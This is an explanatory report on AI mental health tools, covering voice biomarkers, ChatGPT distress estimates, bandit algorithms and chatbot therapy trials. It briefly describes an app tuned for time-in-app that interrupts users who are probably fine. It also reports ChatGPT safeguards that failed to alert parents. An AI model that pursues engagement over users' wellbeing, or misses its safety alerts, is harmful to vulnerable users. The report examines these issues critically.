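Depressed people tend to speak more slowly, hesitate more and pause for longer. Kintsugi, a Californian start-up, built software to detect these signs from a short recording. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) tested the software with 14,898 adults recruited through social media, who answered the question "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds. Three of the five researchers worked for Kintsugi and held shares in it.

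Volunteers counted as having depression if they scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire with nine questions about symptoms. The team trained the software on data from 10,442 of the volunteers and tested it on the other 4,456. Its sensitivity was 71.3% and its specificity 73.5%, but these figures exclude the fifth of the test group that it could not classify. It was much worse at detecting depression in men (59.3% sensitivity) than in women (74.0%). Men made up only 27% of the training group.

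Among these volunteers, just over 45% of whom scored as depressed, 69% of the software's alarms were right. In the earlier example, where 5% were depressed, the same software would give about 357 true alarms and 2,518 false ones, so only 12% would be right.

The PHQ-9 does better, with a sensitivity and specificity of about 88% according to Mazur and colleagues. The argument for using voice tools instead is that doctors rarely hand out the questionnaire. By one estimate, they screen only 4% of primary care patients for depression. A voice tool can run during an ordinary call without giving anyone extra work. In *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a presentation to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Kintsugi's founder, Chang, described the check as "invisible to the patient". She conceded that the software might return no result for 35% of people, but argued that screening the other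 65% would be a vast improvement on 4%.

Kintsugi never got that far. In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang announced that the company was ending commercial operations and releasing its core work for anyone to use. She blamed timing, luck and a distressed market. According to *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (February 2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, the company spent $16 million on regulatory work over four years and never filed its application to the FDA. Chang's presentation, however, refers to a "submission". Clarigent Health also appears to have closed, in early 2025, according to the Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website*. Its app analysed counselling sessions for suicide risk and reached more than 80 schools around Cincinnati. Neither closure is good evidence about accuracy, since start-ups fail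 for many reasons.

*Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* reports encouraging results from combining how people spoke with what they said, using data from a large US health system. But most voice studies still record each person only once. Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues (2026), in *The VOICE-DEP study protocol*, note the shortage of long-term data and of data from patients who don't speak English, and plan to record patients' medical interviews to help address it.

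### What chat logs can reveal

Text can be more direct evidence than heart rate or pauses in speech, because people often write down what is wrong. Just Tech's *Big Bad Feelings*, an essay on AI diagnosis and disability politics, describes a woman in Philadelphia who was diagnosed with depression based on the words she used on Facebook. People give chatbots much more personal material than they post on Facebook.

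OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the percentage of users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
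| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together to get a total. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the same rates, that would be 630,000 people in the first row and 1.35 million in each of the others.

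OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed guides to what such conversations look like, having outside clinicians review its definitions, and measuring how often real conversations matched them. The guide for emotional attachment, for example, separates healthy use from signs that someone is attached to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. A match is not a diagnosis, since a novelist drafting a suicide note for a character could resemble someone in danger. The figures also miss anyone who doesn't tell ChatGPT about their suicidal plans.

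When a condition is this rare, even a small error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose OpenAI's detector for suicidal planning were as accurate as the wearables appear to be (sensitivity 0.89, specificity 0.93). Among 800 million users, it would correctly flag about 1.1 million and wrongly flag 56 million, so only 2% of its alarms would be right. For half of them to be right, specificity would have to be almost 0.999. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease, but it doesn't publish the detector's sensitivity or specificity. If the detector wrongly flagged just one user in a thousand, those errors would account for two-thirds of the 0.15% estimate. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve, and they are best read as orders of magnitude.

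OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature in which automated monitoring for talk of self-harm can lead to an alert to someone the user has chosen. Human reviewers can catch some false alarms, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the volume. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of safeguards that didn't raise an alarm when they should have.

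### Inferring a disability

Software can sometimes infer a disability from a single setting, such as a screen reader. A website can detect that a visitor's device is set to reduce animation or increase contrast. How much a setting reveals depends on who else uses it. Few sighted people run a screen reader all day, but many hearing people turn on captions in noisy rooms or to follow a foreign language, so captions are weak evidence of deafness.

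Inferring a condition from typing and cursor movements takes more guesswork. A program can record how long each key stays down, how much the gaps between keystrokes vary, and whether the cursor shakes or overshoots its target. Tremor, stiffness and muscle weakness can affect these measurements, so a model trained on people with and without a condition could estimate who has it. But an unfamiliar keyboard, cold hands or a bumpy bus ride can affect the measurements too. The base rate is also a problem here. If a condition affects one person in a hundred, only 11% of the alarms from a detector with the wearables' headline accuracy would be correct.

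The FDA has reviewed and authorised software that helps to assess attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and to diagnose autism. Jay Gupta, who described these devices to an FDA advisory committee, said such tools could allow earlier assessment, but warned of inaccurate outputs and inappropriate treatment decisions. An ordinary website that guesses from a visitor's scrolling that they have ADHD has usually had no such review.

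Disability can also distort estimates of mental health. The man with cerebral palsy may speak slowly and with long pauses even when he is happy, and a voice tool could misclassify this as depression. Mazur and colleagues didn't ask their volunteers about conditions that affect speech, so their results can't show how often this would happen. A wristband could make the same error with a wheelchair user's low step count. Comparing people's data with their own earlier data would help, provided that the disability is stable.

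An app can often be made easier to use without inferring a diagnosis. If someone keeps missing a button, the app can offer a bigger one without determining whether the person has Parkinson's disease or is riding on a moving bus.

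## How does the system decide what to change?

When an app estimates that its user is probably stressed, it could offer an exercise, soften its tone, alert a clinician or stay silent. Developers handle this choice in several ways, from settings that the user controls to language models that compose a reply from stored memories and the current conversation.

### Settings and fixed rules

The simplest method leaves the decision to the user. Someone who limits an app to one reminder a day has changed its behaviour without the system inferring anything. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, call this customisation. They consider it more transparent than inference, but it takes effort and disadvantages people who lack the time, confidence or technical skill to adjust the settings.

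Choice can also improve treatment. *Personalized Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavior Therapy With Midtreatment Stepped Care* describes a Swedish trial of online therapy for anxiety in which patients who picked their own modules and type of therapist support improved more than those who got the standard version. Choosing when reminders arrive seems to matter less. In *Role of Tailored Timing and Frequency Prompts*, 87 health care workers took an online stress course with either standard reminders or reminders matched to goals they had set beforehand. The tailored reminders were popular (39 of 40 people liked them), but the group that got them did not log in more often or complete more exercises.

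Fixed rules make part of the decision. In *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health*, van Genugten, Thong and colleagues (2025) found five mental health programs that were labelled adaptive in this sense, most of which used simple decision trees. One, for depression, asks users five times a day whether anything stressful has happened in the past three hours. If so, it asks what kind of event it was and whether it set off rumination. If the person is also free to respond (not driving, for example), the app sends an exercise that fits the trigger. Otherwise it sends nothing. Another program, for soldiers with insomnia, suggests a sleep tip based on their sleep diaries, and a clinician decides whether it suits the patient.

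Rules can also respond to estimated emotions. In 2010 Sidney D'Mello, Arthur Graesser and colleagues tested a version of the tutoring program AutoTutor that estimated boredom, confusion and frustration from students' faces, posture and dialogue, and chose encouraging replies to match. They had 84 students use either this version or the regular one for two half-hour sessions. The emotion-sensitive tutor helped students who knew little about the subject, but only in the second session. Students who already knew the subject well did not benefit.

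In 2005, Clifford Nass and colleagues tested how a car's voice affects happy and upset drivers. They used video clips to make 40 people happy or upset, then had them drive a simulator for 20 minutes while the car talked to them in an energetic or a subdued voice. People had fewer accidents when the voice matched their mood. The researchers had created the moods, so the car did not have to detect them. In a real car, the benefit would also depend on how often the software identified the driver's mood correctly.

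### Weighing confidence against consequences

A rule such as "if the user is stressed, offer a breathing exercise" leaves open how sure the system has to be. Decision theory answers this by choosing the action with the highest expected value of the objective, given the estimated state:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s} P(s \mid x)\, V(a, s)$$

Here x stands for the signals, P(s | x) for the estimated probability that the user is in state s, and V(a, s) for the value of action a in that state.

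Suppose a breathing exercise is worth +2 if the user is stressed and −1 if she isn't, because then it interrupts her needlessly. Silence is worth 0 either way. If the app is 70% confident that she is stressed, the exercise is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1, so the app offers it. At 30% confidence, the exercise is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.1, so the app stays silent.

Offering the exercise breaks even when there is a one-in-three chance that the user is stressed. An app can be right to offer it even when the user is probably not stressed, because a needless exercise does little harm. If a false alarm carried a penalty of five points instead of one, as a needless referral to a psychiatrist might, the app would need to be more than 71% confident. In the screening example, only 40% of the depression detector's alarms were right, which is well below that threshold.

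The values depend on the objective. Suppose the developer switches from counting the benefit that users report to counting minutes in the app. A notification about the exercise leads a stressed user to spend four minutes in the app and an unstressed user to spend two.

| Option | Value if stressed | Value if not | Expected value at 70% | Expected value at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, by reported benefit | +2 | −1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
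| Exercise, by minutes in the app | 4 | 2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Silence, by either measure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the app is 30% confident that a user is stressed, it now interrupts her even though she is probably fine and its estimate of her stress hasn't changed. It would interrupt her at any level of confidence. If the developer added a third option, an open-ended question about her day that kept her talking for ten minutes, the app would choose it over the exercise even when she was very likely stressed.

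*You Are in Control of Your State* (2026) argues that mental health apps built on engagement objectives "cannot, by construction" deliver well-being at scale. The example supports a weaker claim. At 70% confidence, both objectives favour the exercise over silence. An engagement-driven app could do some good whenever the most engaging option is also helpful, but its developer could not be sure that this was usually the case.

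### Learning which action works

In practice, nobody knows in advance that an exercise is worth +2. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that learns such values by trial and error. It is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing a row of them has to divide her money between trying each machine and playing the one that has paid best so far. "Contextual" means the best choice can depend on the situation.

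Google tested a contextual bandit on people who walked less than they wanted or needed to. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, sent Fitbit users one message a day for 60 days. The algorithm had three parts:

- The state was what the system had on record about the user that day, including age, answers to a survey about barriers to exercise, recent steps, the day of the week and reactions to earlier messages.
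- The action was one of 12 combinations of six themes, such as planning or the benefits of walking, with morning or afternoon delivery.
- The reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours, relative to what that person had usually walked before the study. For someone who normally took 6,000 steps, a day with 6,600 would count as a 10% gain.

From past results, the algorithm predicted the reward for each action in the user's current state. It then chose the action with the highest prediction:

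$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \mathbb{E}[r \mid x, a]$$

This is the same decision rule without the middle step of labelling the user "tired" or "unmotivated". The system calculated the expected reward r directly from the data x. If it had always followed these predictions, it could not have corrected wrong predictions about the other messages. It therefore followed them with a probability of 0.7 or 0.8 and otherwise picked one of the 12 actions at random.

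The trial randomised 13,463 people to the learning algorithm, random messages, messages chosen by a fixed rule or no messages. The fixed rule favoured messages about the barriers each person had reported in the survey. Lee and colleagues analysed data from the 7,711 people who met the entry criteria and had enough step data. The table shows how the groups differed in their change in daily steps since the month before the study.

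| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned messages vs none | +296 | +210 |
| Learned vs random | +218 | +147 (not significant) |
| Learned vs fixed rule | +238 | +135 (not significant) |
| Fixed rule vs random | −20 (not significant) | +12 (not significant) |
| Random vs none | +78 (not significant) | +63 (not significant) |

Learning clearly helped in the first month. But the researchers had chosen the second month for their main comparisons, and by then the advantage over random and rule-based messages was too small to rule out chance.

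The fixed rule did no better than random selection, even though behavioural scientists had designed it around each person's answers. People who reported that their surroundings made exercise difficult got more messages about using those surroundings, and these were the least popular. Comments suggested that the messages often relied on pavements or stairs that weren't nearby. The survey also recorded people's barriers only once, although barriers may change between workdays and weekends.

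It is unclear how much of the algorithm's success came from adapting to individuals. The algorithm sent more messages about ability than random selection did, and users liked those best. It also sent more messages in the later time slot, which worked better across all themes. It could have learned both patterns from the group's overall responses. A trial of individual adaptation would need another arm, in which everyone gets the messages that work best on average.

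*Effectiveness of a digital health intervention* reports more striking results from a smaller trial, in which 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression received messages for 24 weeks. Daily steps rose by 19% with messages selected by a learning algorithm, 1.6% with random messages and 3.9% in the control group. In both studies the reward was something a wristband or phone could count. Relief from stress is harder to use as a reward because the system has to ask about it or infer it, and any errors in the inference affect what the system learns.

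### Choosing the moment

A well-chosen message can still arrive at a bad time, such as during a meeting. Researchers call a program that chooses when to offer support a just-in-time adaptive intervention. At each decision point, a moment when it could act, the program tries to estimate whether the person needs support and whether they can use it then. For example, a person may need support most during a panic attack, but that may be a poor time to read about breathing.

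Theories of behaviour seldom specify when a system should prompt someone, so Klasnja and colleagues proposed the micro-randomised trial in 2015. An ordinary trial randomises each person once, to the app or a comparison group, while a micro-randomised trial does so at every decision point, to a prompt or no prompt. Researchers then measure what happens shortly afterwards. Each participant supplies hundreds of comparisons, which researchers can use to check whether prompts work better in some situations than in others.

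The best-known example is HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) followed 44 people for six weeks. Up to five times a day, at times the participants had chosen, the app had a 30% chance of suggesting a walk, a 30% chance of suggesting a break from sitting and a 40% chance of sending nothing. The app tailored its suggestions to the person's current situation, and the study measured how many steps they took in the next 30 minutes.

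On average, a suggestion of either kind added 35 steps to the usual 253, a gain of 14% that narrowly missed statistical significance. Walking suggestions added 59 steps (24%), and suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. At the start of the study, a walking suggestion added 271 steps, more than doubling the step count, but the effect shrank sharply as the weeks went on. A test lasting only a few days would have made the app look far more effective than it was.

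The HeartSteps team later reconsidered its objective. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version used a learning algorithm to maximise steps in the 30 minutes after a suggestion. Newer research indicated that coming to feel good about exercise predicts whether people keep doing it better than short bursts of activity do. The third version will therefore measure feelings about exercise and pair walking suggestions with something pleasant. Even developers with no interest in keeping people in an app can choose an objective that is easy to count but is a poor measure of what they want to achieve.

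The same design can supply the values for a stress app. *Sense2Stop* describes a trial with people trying to give up smoking. Software on their phones uses sensor data to classify each minute as probably stressed or probably not, then randomly sends either a prompt to do a stress exercise or nothing. Participants get about three prompts a day. The researchers can estimate the two numbers assumed in the breathing example by comparing what happens with and without a prompt in both kinds of minute.

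Depression studies of this kind are still at an early stage. In *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, Elmer, Wolf and colleagues (2025) tested whether the method was practical with 25 people waiting for psychotherapy. Over 18 days, their answers to short surveys triggered 377 prompts to contact people they knew.

### Does tailoring beat untailored prompts?

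Nobody has shown convincingly that adapting support to the user improves mental health. The largest recent review, *Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions* (von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2025), pooled trials of apps that offer support during daily life and found an average effect size of 0.15. On a depression questionnaire with a standard deviation of five points, that is a difference of less than one point.

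The figure is weak evidence about the effect of tailoring. Only eight of the 23 studies tested programs that adapted to the user's momentary state, and the rest used simpler triggers such as fixed times. The comparison groups were on a waitlist, received usual care, used another program or got no treatment. To isolate the effect of tailoring, a trial must give both groups the same exercises and vary only how the app selects or times them. *A systematic review on personalization of treatment components in IBIs* (internet-based interventions) shows that such comparisons are rare in online therapy too. It cites an earlier review that found only two, both old. In these, one group got a personalised selection and order of modules, and the other got the standard version.

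The few direct comparisons for stress are small, and their results are mixed. *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (2024) describes a four-week study in which 29 parents of young children received one-minute exercises, some chosen at random and some to suit the parent's situation. It reports that parents used the tailored exercises more and benefited more from them. In a four-week workplace study cited in *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), people completed more exercises when sensors triggered the prompts than when the prompts came on a schedule, but their stress didn't fall significantly more. Better timing may get people to do more exercises without making the exercises more useful.

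*Effective trialing of digital interventions in daily life* (Ebner-Priemer, Deserno and Reichert, 2026) gives several reasons why promising pilots lead to disappointing trials. One is that people stop using the apps. Across 70 trials of mental health apps, only 34% of users completed the whole program. Another is that developers often choose actions based on differences between people, which can differ from what happens within one person. For example, physically active people have lower blood pressure than inactive people, but exercise raises a person's blood pressure while they are doing it. Similarly, even if people who socialise more are happier, a prompt to ring a friend may not cheer up a particular user tonight. Randomising the prompts within each person would test that directly.

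### Language models with memory

A language model can choose from far more than 12 messages because it writes a new one each time. As with emotion labels, it generates the most probable words given the preceding text, usually without calculating an expected value for each possible message. The objective influences its choice indirectly, through the developer's instructions and through training, which often rewards replies that users approve of.

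Memory works by adding to that text. The model itself doesn't change between conversations. A separate program saves notes about the user and adds some of them to the text along with the new message. If a student mentioned an exam last week, the assistant can ask how it went only if the program includes that note.

Shimgekar and colleagues built a stress chatbot on GPT-4.1-mini that shows the process in detail. Users wore an Oura ring, which supplied about 160 measurements a day, too many to hand over directly. The system condensed them in stages:

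1. It archived all the raw data, which the language model never saw.
2. A fixed rule compared the previous day with the user's own average and wrote a plain sentence about each measurement, such as how much sleep had fallen. It described changes of less than 5% as stable.
3. The language model wrote a cautious interpretation of these sentences, along with a summary of past conversations.
4. Before each chat, the system picked the eight sentences most relevant to what the user had just written and attached a hint to each, for instance to offer something calming for the body if heart rate was up.

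The chatbot received all this in a hidden message, together with the user's account of a recent stressful event and ratings of how they felt. It also saw the last 12 messages of the conversation. When it gave advice, it was instructed to recommend one skill from a list of 48 drawn from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches ways to tolerate distress and manage emotions. If the ring data conflicted with the user's account, the user's account took priority.

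The memory changed the conversations. Over four weeks, 30 people used the ring-based chatbot and 30 used one that remembered only past chats. The ring-based chatbot mentioned physical activity in 72% of sessions and recommended body-related skills more often (14.5% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the other chatbot). Its users were three times as likely to praise the personalisation.

It is less clear that the memory helped with stress. Scores on a 40-point stress scale fell from 23.9 to 20.5 with the ring data and from 22.4 to 21.6 without it, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and the group with the rings started out more stressed, so some of its improvement may have been a return towards normal levels. Mood improved by about the same amount during a session with either chatbot.

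The chatbot could still interpret accurate data poorly. One participant blamed themselves for a few unproductive days, and the chatbot attributed their low mood to signs of stress and poor recovery in the ring data. The participant replied that they had used their energy travelling with a partner. The ring had correctly recorded more activity, but not that the participant was on holiday.

Other designs try to track emotion more closely. *Aura* (2026) describes a language model that adapts its answer partway through based on the user's facial reactions, which the paper treats as noisy evidence. The companion in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) begins with a calibration exercise in which users describe a recent emotional event and rate how it felt. It then estimates their emotional state before and after giving guidance and uses the difference to adjust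 later advice.

In that last step, the system evaluates its own success. If it mistakes polite thanks for relief, it will record the advice as helpful and be more likely to give it again. Asking the user for another rating after the conversation would check the result without relying on the system's inference about how they feel.

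## Do these systems improve mental well-being?

Chatbots built for mental health modestly reduce symptoms of depression over a few weeks, mainly in people who already have symptoms. The evidence on anxiety is weaker, and few trials have followed anyone for longer than three months. The size of the benefit depends on whether the comparison group got nothing, a workbook, ChatGPT or a course of therapy.

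### The pooled results

*Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 randomised trials. On average, chatbot users ended up with lower depression scores than the comparison groups (an effect size of 0.31, or about 1.5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of five) and lower anxiety scores (an effect size of 0.28).

The effect on depression was 0.64 in groups of patients, some of whom had physical conditions such as diabetes. It was 0.34 in people with milder symptoms and only 0.07 in the general population. Sohn and colleagues mention that healthy people have few symptoms to reduce, which may explain this pattern. They also suggest that part of it may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move back towards the average. This is less likely, because scores in the comparison group also move, so randomisation should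 largely cancel out the effect.

Two other reviews covered only chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, included only adults with at least mild symptoms, which may be why they found a larger effect on depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* covers fewer trials.

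| Review | Trials pooled (depression, anxiety) | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues | 38, 34 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Gong and colleagues, end of treatment | 27, 25 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Gong and colleagues, one to six months later | 9, 8 | 0.32 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | 10, 8 | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |

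All of these averages are uncertain. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of their results as low, and as very low for anxiety at follow-up. They estimated that the effect on depression in a new trial could range from 1.23 in the chatbot's favour to 0.13 against it. Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of their 39 trials to be at high risk of bias, mostly because people who knew they were using a chatbot rated their own symptoms. They also found signs that trials with disappointing results for depression had gone unpublished, though Gong and colleagues found no such signs.

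Most of this evidence concerns older chatbots, which pick from prepared replies. Only eight of the trials in Sohn and colleagues' review tested generative chatbots, which write their own. The generative chatbots' average effect was not statistically significant, but eight trials are too few to show whether they work better or worse than the older ones.

### Compared with a waitlist

The best-known trial of a generative chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019. They recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them had unlimited access to Therabot, which prompted them to talk about how they felt. The prompts then stopped, but participants could still start conversations for another four weeks. The other 104 were on a waitlist.

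Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% in users with depression and 31% in those with generalised anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in users at risk of an eating disorder.

These percentages measure the change from users' own starting scores, and people on the waitlist improved too. By the eighth week, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and 4.2 points in the waitlist group. In the journal *NEJM AI*, the researchers reported effect sizes of 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorder symptoms, all well above the pooled averages.

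Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, called the results comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". But the trial had no therapy group, so his comparison relies on other studies with different patients.

A waitlist group shows how much people would have improved anyway, as bad spells pass and extreme scores move back toward the average. It can't separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of expecting to get better, because participants rate their own moods and know whether they are getting help from a new app. People on a waitlist may also put off other steps, such as seeing a doctor, because they expect treatment soon, and so do worse than they otherwise would.

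Expecting a treatment to help can substantially affect results. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, cite an estimate of 0.28 for the placebo effect of digital treatments, nearly as large as the average benefit in Sohn and colleagues' review. Subtracting the placebo estimate from that average would be wrong, since many of the trials gave the comparison group something to do.

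Gong and colleagues did not find the expected larger effect on depression in trials where the comparison group got nothing. The effect was 0.49 in those trials and 0.60 in trials where the comparison group got an alternative, which could be as little as usual care. But the trials also differed in their patients and chatbots, so trials that test one chatbot against several alternatives are more informative.

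### Compared with group therapy

Kai, a chatbot that works through messaging apps, has outperformed therapists in one respect. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) describes a trial with 995 Israeli university students in mild to moderate distress. For 12 weeks, 336 used Kai, 331 were offered weekly 90-minute group sessions led by licensed psychologists, and 328 were on a waitlist.

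Anxiety fell more, and well-being and life satisfaction rose more, in the Kai group than in either of the other groups. Depression fell more in the Kai group than in the waitlist group. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder were similar in all three.

Kai did better than group therapy in this trial, but group therapy didn't reduce these students' anxiety significantly more than the waitlist did. The result therefore doesn't show that Kai can match a therapist who is helping. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches*, includes a second experiment comparing Kai with individual therapy, which would be a harder test.

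Kai also had human support. According to a news release on EurekAlert!, the system alerts a team available around the clock when it detects signs of acute distress. The lead researcher, Anat Shoshani, is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes Kai.

### Compared with workbooks and ChatGPT

Researchers can only tell whether conversation and personalisation add anything if the comparison group also gets something useful. The developers of Limbic Care, a therapy app built on a language model, came close to such a test when they randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to either the app or PDF workbooks with the same CBT exercises.

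Over six weeks, people spent an average of 61 minutes on the app, nearly four times the 16 minutes spent on the workbooks. Yet symptoms improved by about the same amount with both. Depression scores fell by 3.0 points with the app and 2.8 with the workbooks, while anxiety scores fell by 2.7 points with the app and 3.5 with the workbooks.

The developers looked for a benefit among people who used the app's most personal feature, a guided session that explores a problem and recommends exercises to suit it. About 30% of app users completed at least one, and anxiety fell faster in those who did more of them. But people chose whether to do the sessions, so those who did may have been more motivated from the start. People who completed a guided session improved no more in anxiety or depression than people who had made real use of the workbooks, though they improved more in everyday functioning.

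*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) tested whether a specialised chatbot works better than ChatGPT. The study compared 44 people who used ChatMind, a chatbot that helps users find small steps towards solving a problem, with 60 who talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them and 43 who received no intervention. Both chatbot groups were asked to hold nine conversations over three weeks.

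Compared with no treatment, depression scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. Both differences were statistically significant but smaller than the 3.3 points that researchers commonly treat as the smallest change that matters to patients. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire.

The two chatbots differed by 0.2 points, but this doesn't establish that they work equally well. The 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's.

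A larger trial did find an advantage for a specialised chatbot, Nancy. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild symptoms to Nancy, ChatGPT, a self-help e-book or a waitlist. After 28 days, depression scores had fallen 2.1 points more with Nancy than with ChatGPT. The Kuta trial could not rule out a difference of that size, so the two trials don't contradict each other.

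But the other results are odd. People who used Nancy did 3.0 points better than the waitlist group and 5.8 points better than people who got an e-book about mental health, so the e-book group did nearly three points worse than people who got nothing. Perhaps the e-book disappointed them, or there was a problem with dropout or measurement. ChatGPT users also did only about 0.8 points better than the waitlist group, compared with 2.5 points better than no treatment in Kuta's trial.

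Users found Nancy and ChatGPT about equally empathetic and had conversations of similar length with them. If Nancy's advantage is real, it probably came from the chatbot's advice rather than from seeming warmer. The four groups did not differ significantly in positive or negative feelings.

All the differences in this table are on the same questionnaire, the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27:

| Chatbot | Compared with | Weeks | Extra fall in depression score |
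|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waitlist | 8 | 3.7 |
| Nancy | Waitlist | 4 | 3.0 |
| ChatMind | No treatment | 3 | 2.7 |
| ChatGPT (Kuta's trial) | No treatment | 3 | 2.5 |
| Nancy | E-book | 4 | 5.8 |
| Nancy | ChatGPT | 4 | 2.1 |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 3 | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Limbic Care | PDF workbooks | 6 | 0.2 (not significant) |

Apart from the strange e-book result, the chatbots' advantage shrinks when the comparison group gets something useful. Generative chatbots seem better than nothing for mild or moderate depression, but it isn't clear that they're better than a good workbook, or that specialised chatbots are better than ChatGPT.

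### Who stays, who volunteers and how long it lasts

Dropout can make an app look better than it is. Suppose an app lowers depression scores by 6 points in 60 of its 100 users and does nothing for the other 40. If those 40 drop out and the researchers count only the people who stay, the average improvement is 6 points instead of 3.6. Researchers can guard against this by analysing everyone they randomised and estimating the missing scores, but 16 of the 29 trials in Gong and colleagues' review counted only people who finished.

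Estimating the missing scores helps less when many people drop out. Kuta analysed everyone who completed the first questionnaire, but the paper gives conflicting figures for how many completed the last one. The figure is 92 of the 147 in the text but 71 in a table of participants. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

Dropout tends to be higher outside trials, where nobody sends reminders or pays people to complete surveys. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites dropout rates of up to 96% for digital treatments without human guidance. Even in the Limbic trial, use of the app fell from 21 minutes in the first week to 5 in the last.

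Volunteers also differ from people who don't volunteer. Kuta recruited partly through a wellness app with the same parent company as ChatMind, and most participants already had a favourable view of AI. Those with the most favourable views were more likely to complete the final survey. The results may not apply to people who distrust chatbots and are given one by their doctor.

A pilot study of Ash, another generative chatbot, has several of these problems. Hull and colleagues, two of whom worked for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, followed 305 adults who had responded to advertisements. Depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations over ten weeks, but there was no comparison group, so this figure includes any recovery that would have happened anyway. The study also left out people who never completed a second questionnaire. Even so, 48% of the participants fell into a group that the researchers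 called non-responders.

People who used Ash more tended to improve more, but that doesn't show that using it helped. Someone who starts to feel better may find it easier to keep using an app, and someone who finds it useless will probably stop.

Short follow-up makes it unclear whether these systems have a lasting effect on depression. Most depressive episodes end within months anyway, so a fall in symptoms after four weeks may mean only that people recovered a little sooner. Gong and colleagues found a smaller effect on depression at follow-up, and it was no longer statistically significant when they separated trials with less than three months of follow-up from those with more. Kai users still reported greater well-being three months after the trial, but by then many students had stopped responding.

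### Are they safe?

Sohn and colleagues found that 23 of their 39 trials reported no systematic monitoring of safety, so those 23 can't provide evidence that the chatbots are safe.

The trials that did look for harm are somewhat reassuring. In the Limbic trial, 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported an adverse event, which could be anything from a fall to stress at work. None of the serious events was related to the treatment. *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* (Baranwal, 2026) reports no serious adverse effects in the Kai trial.

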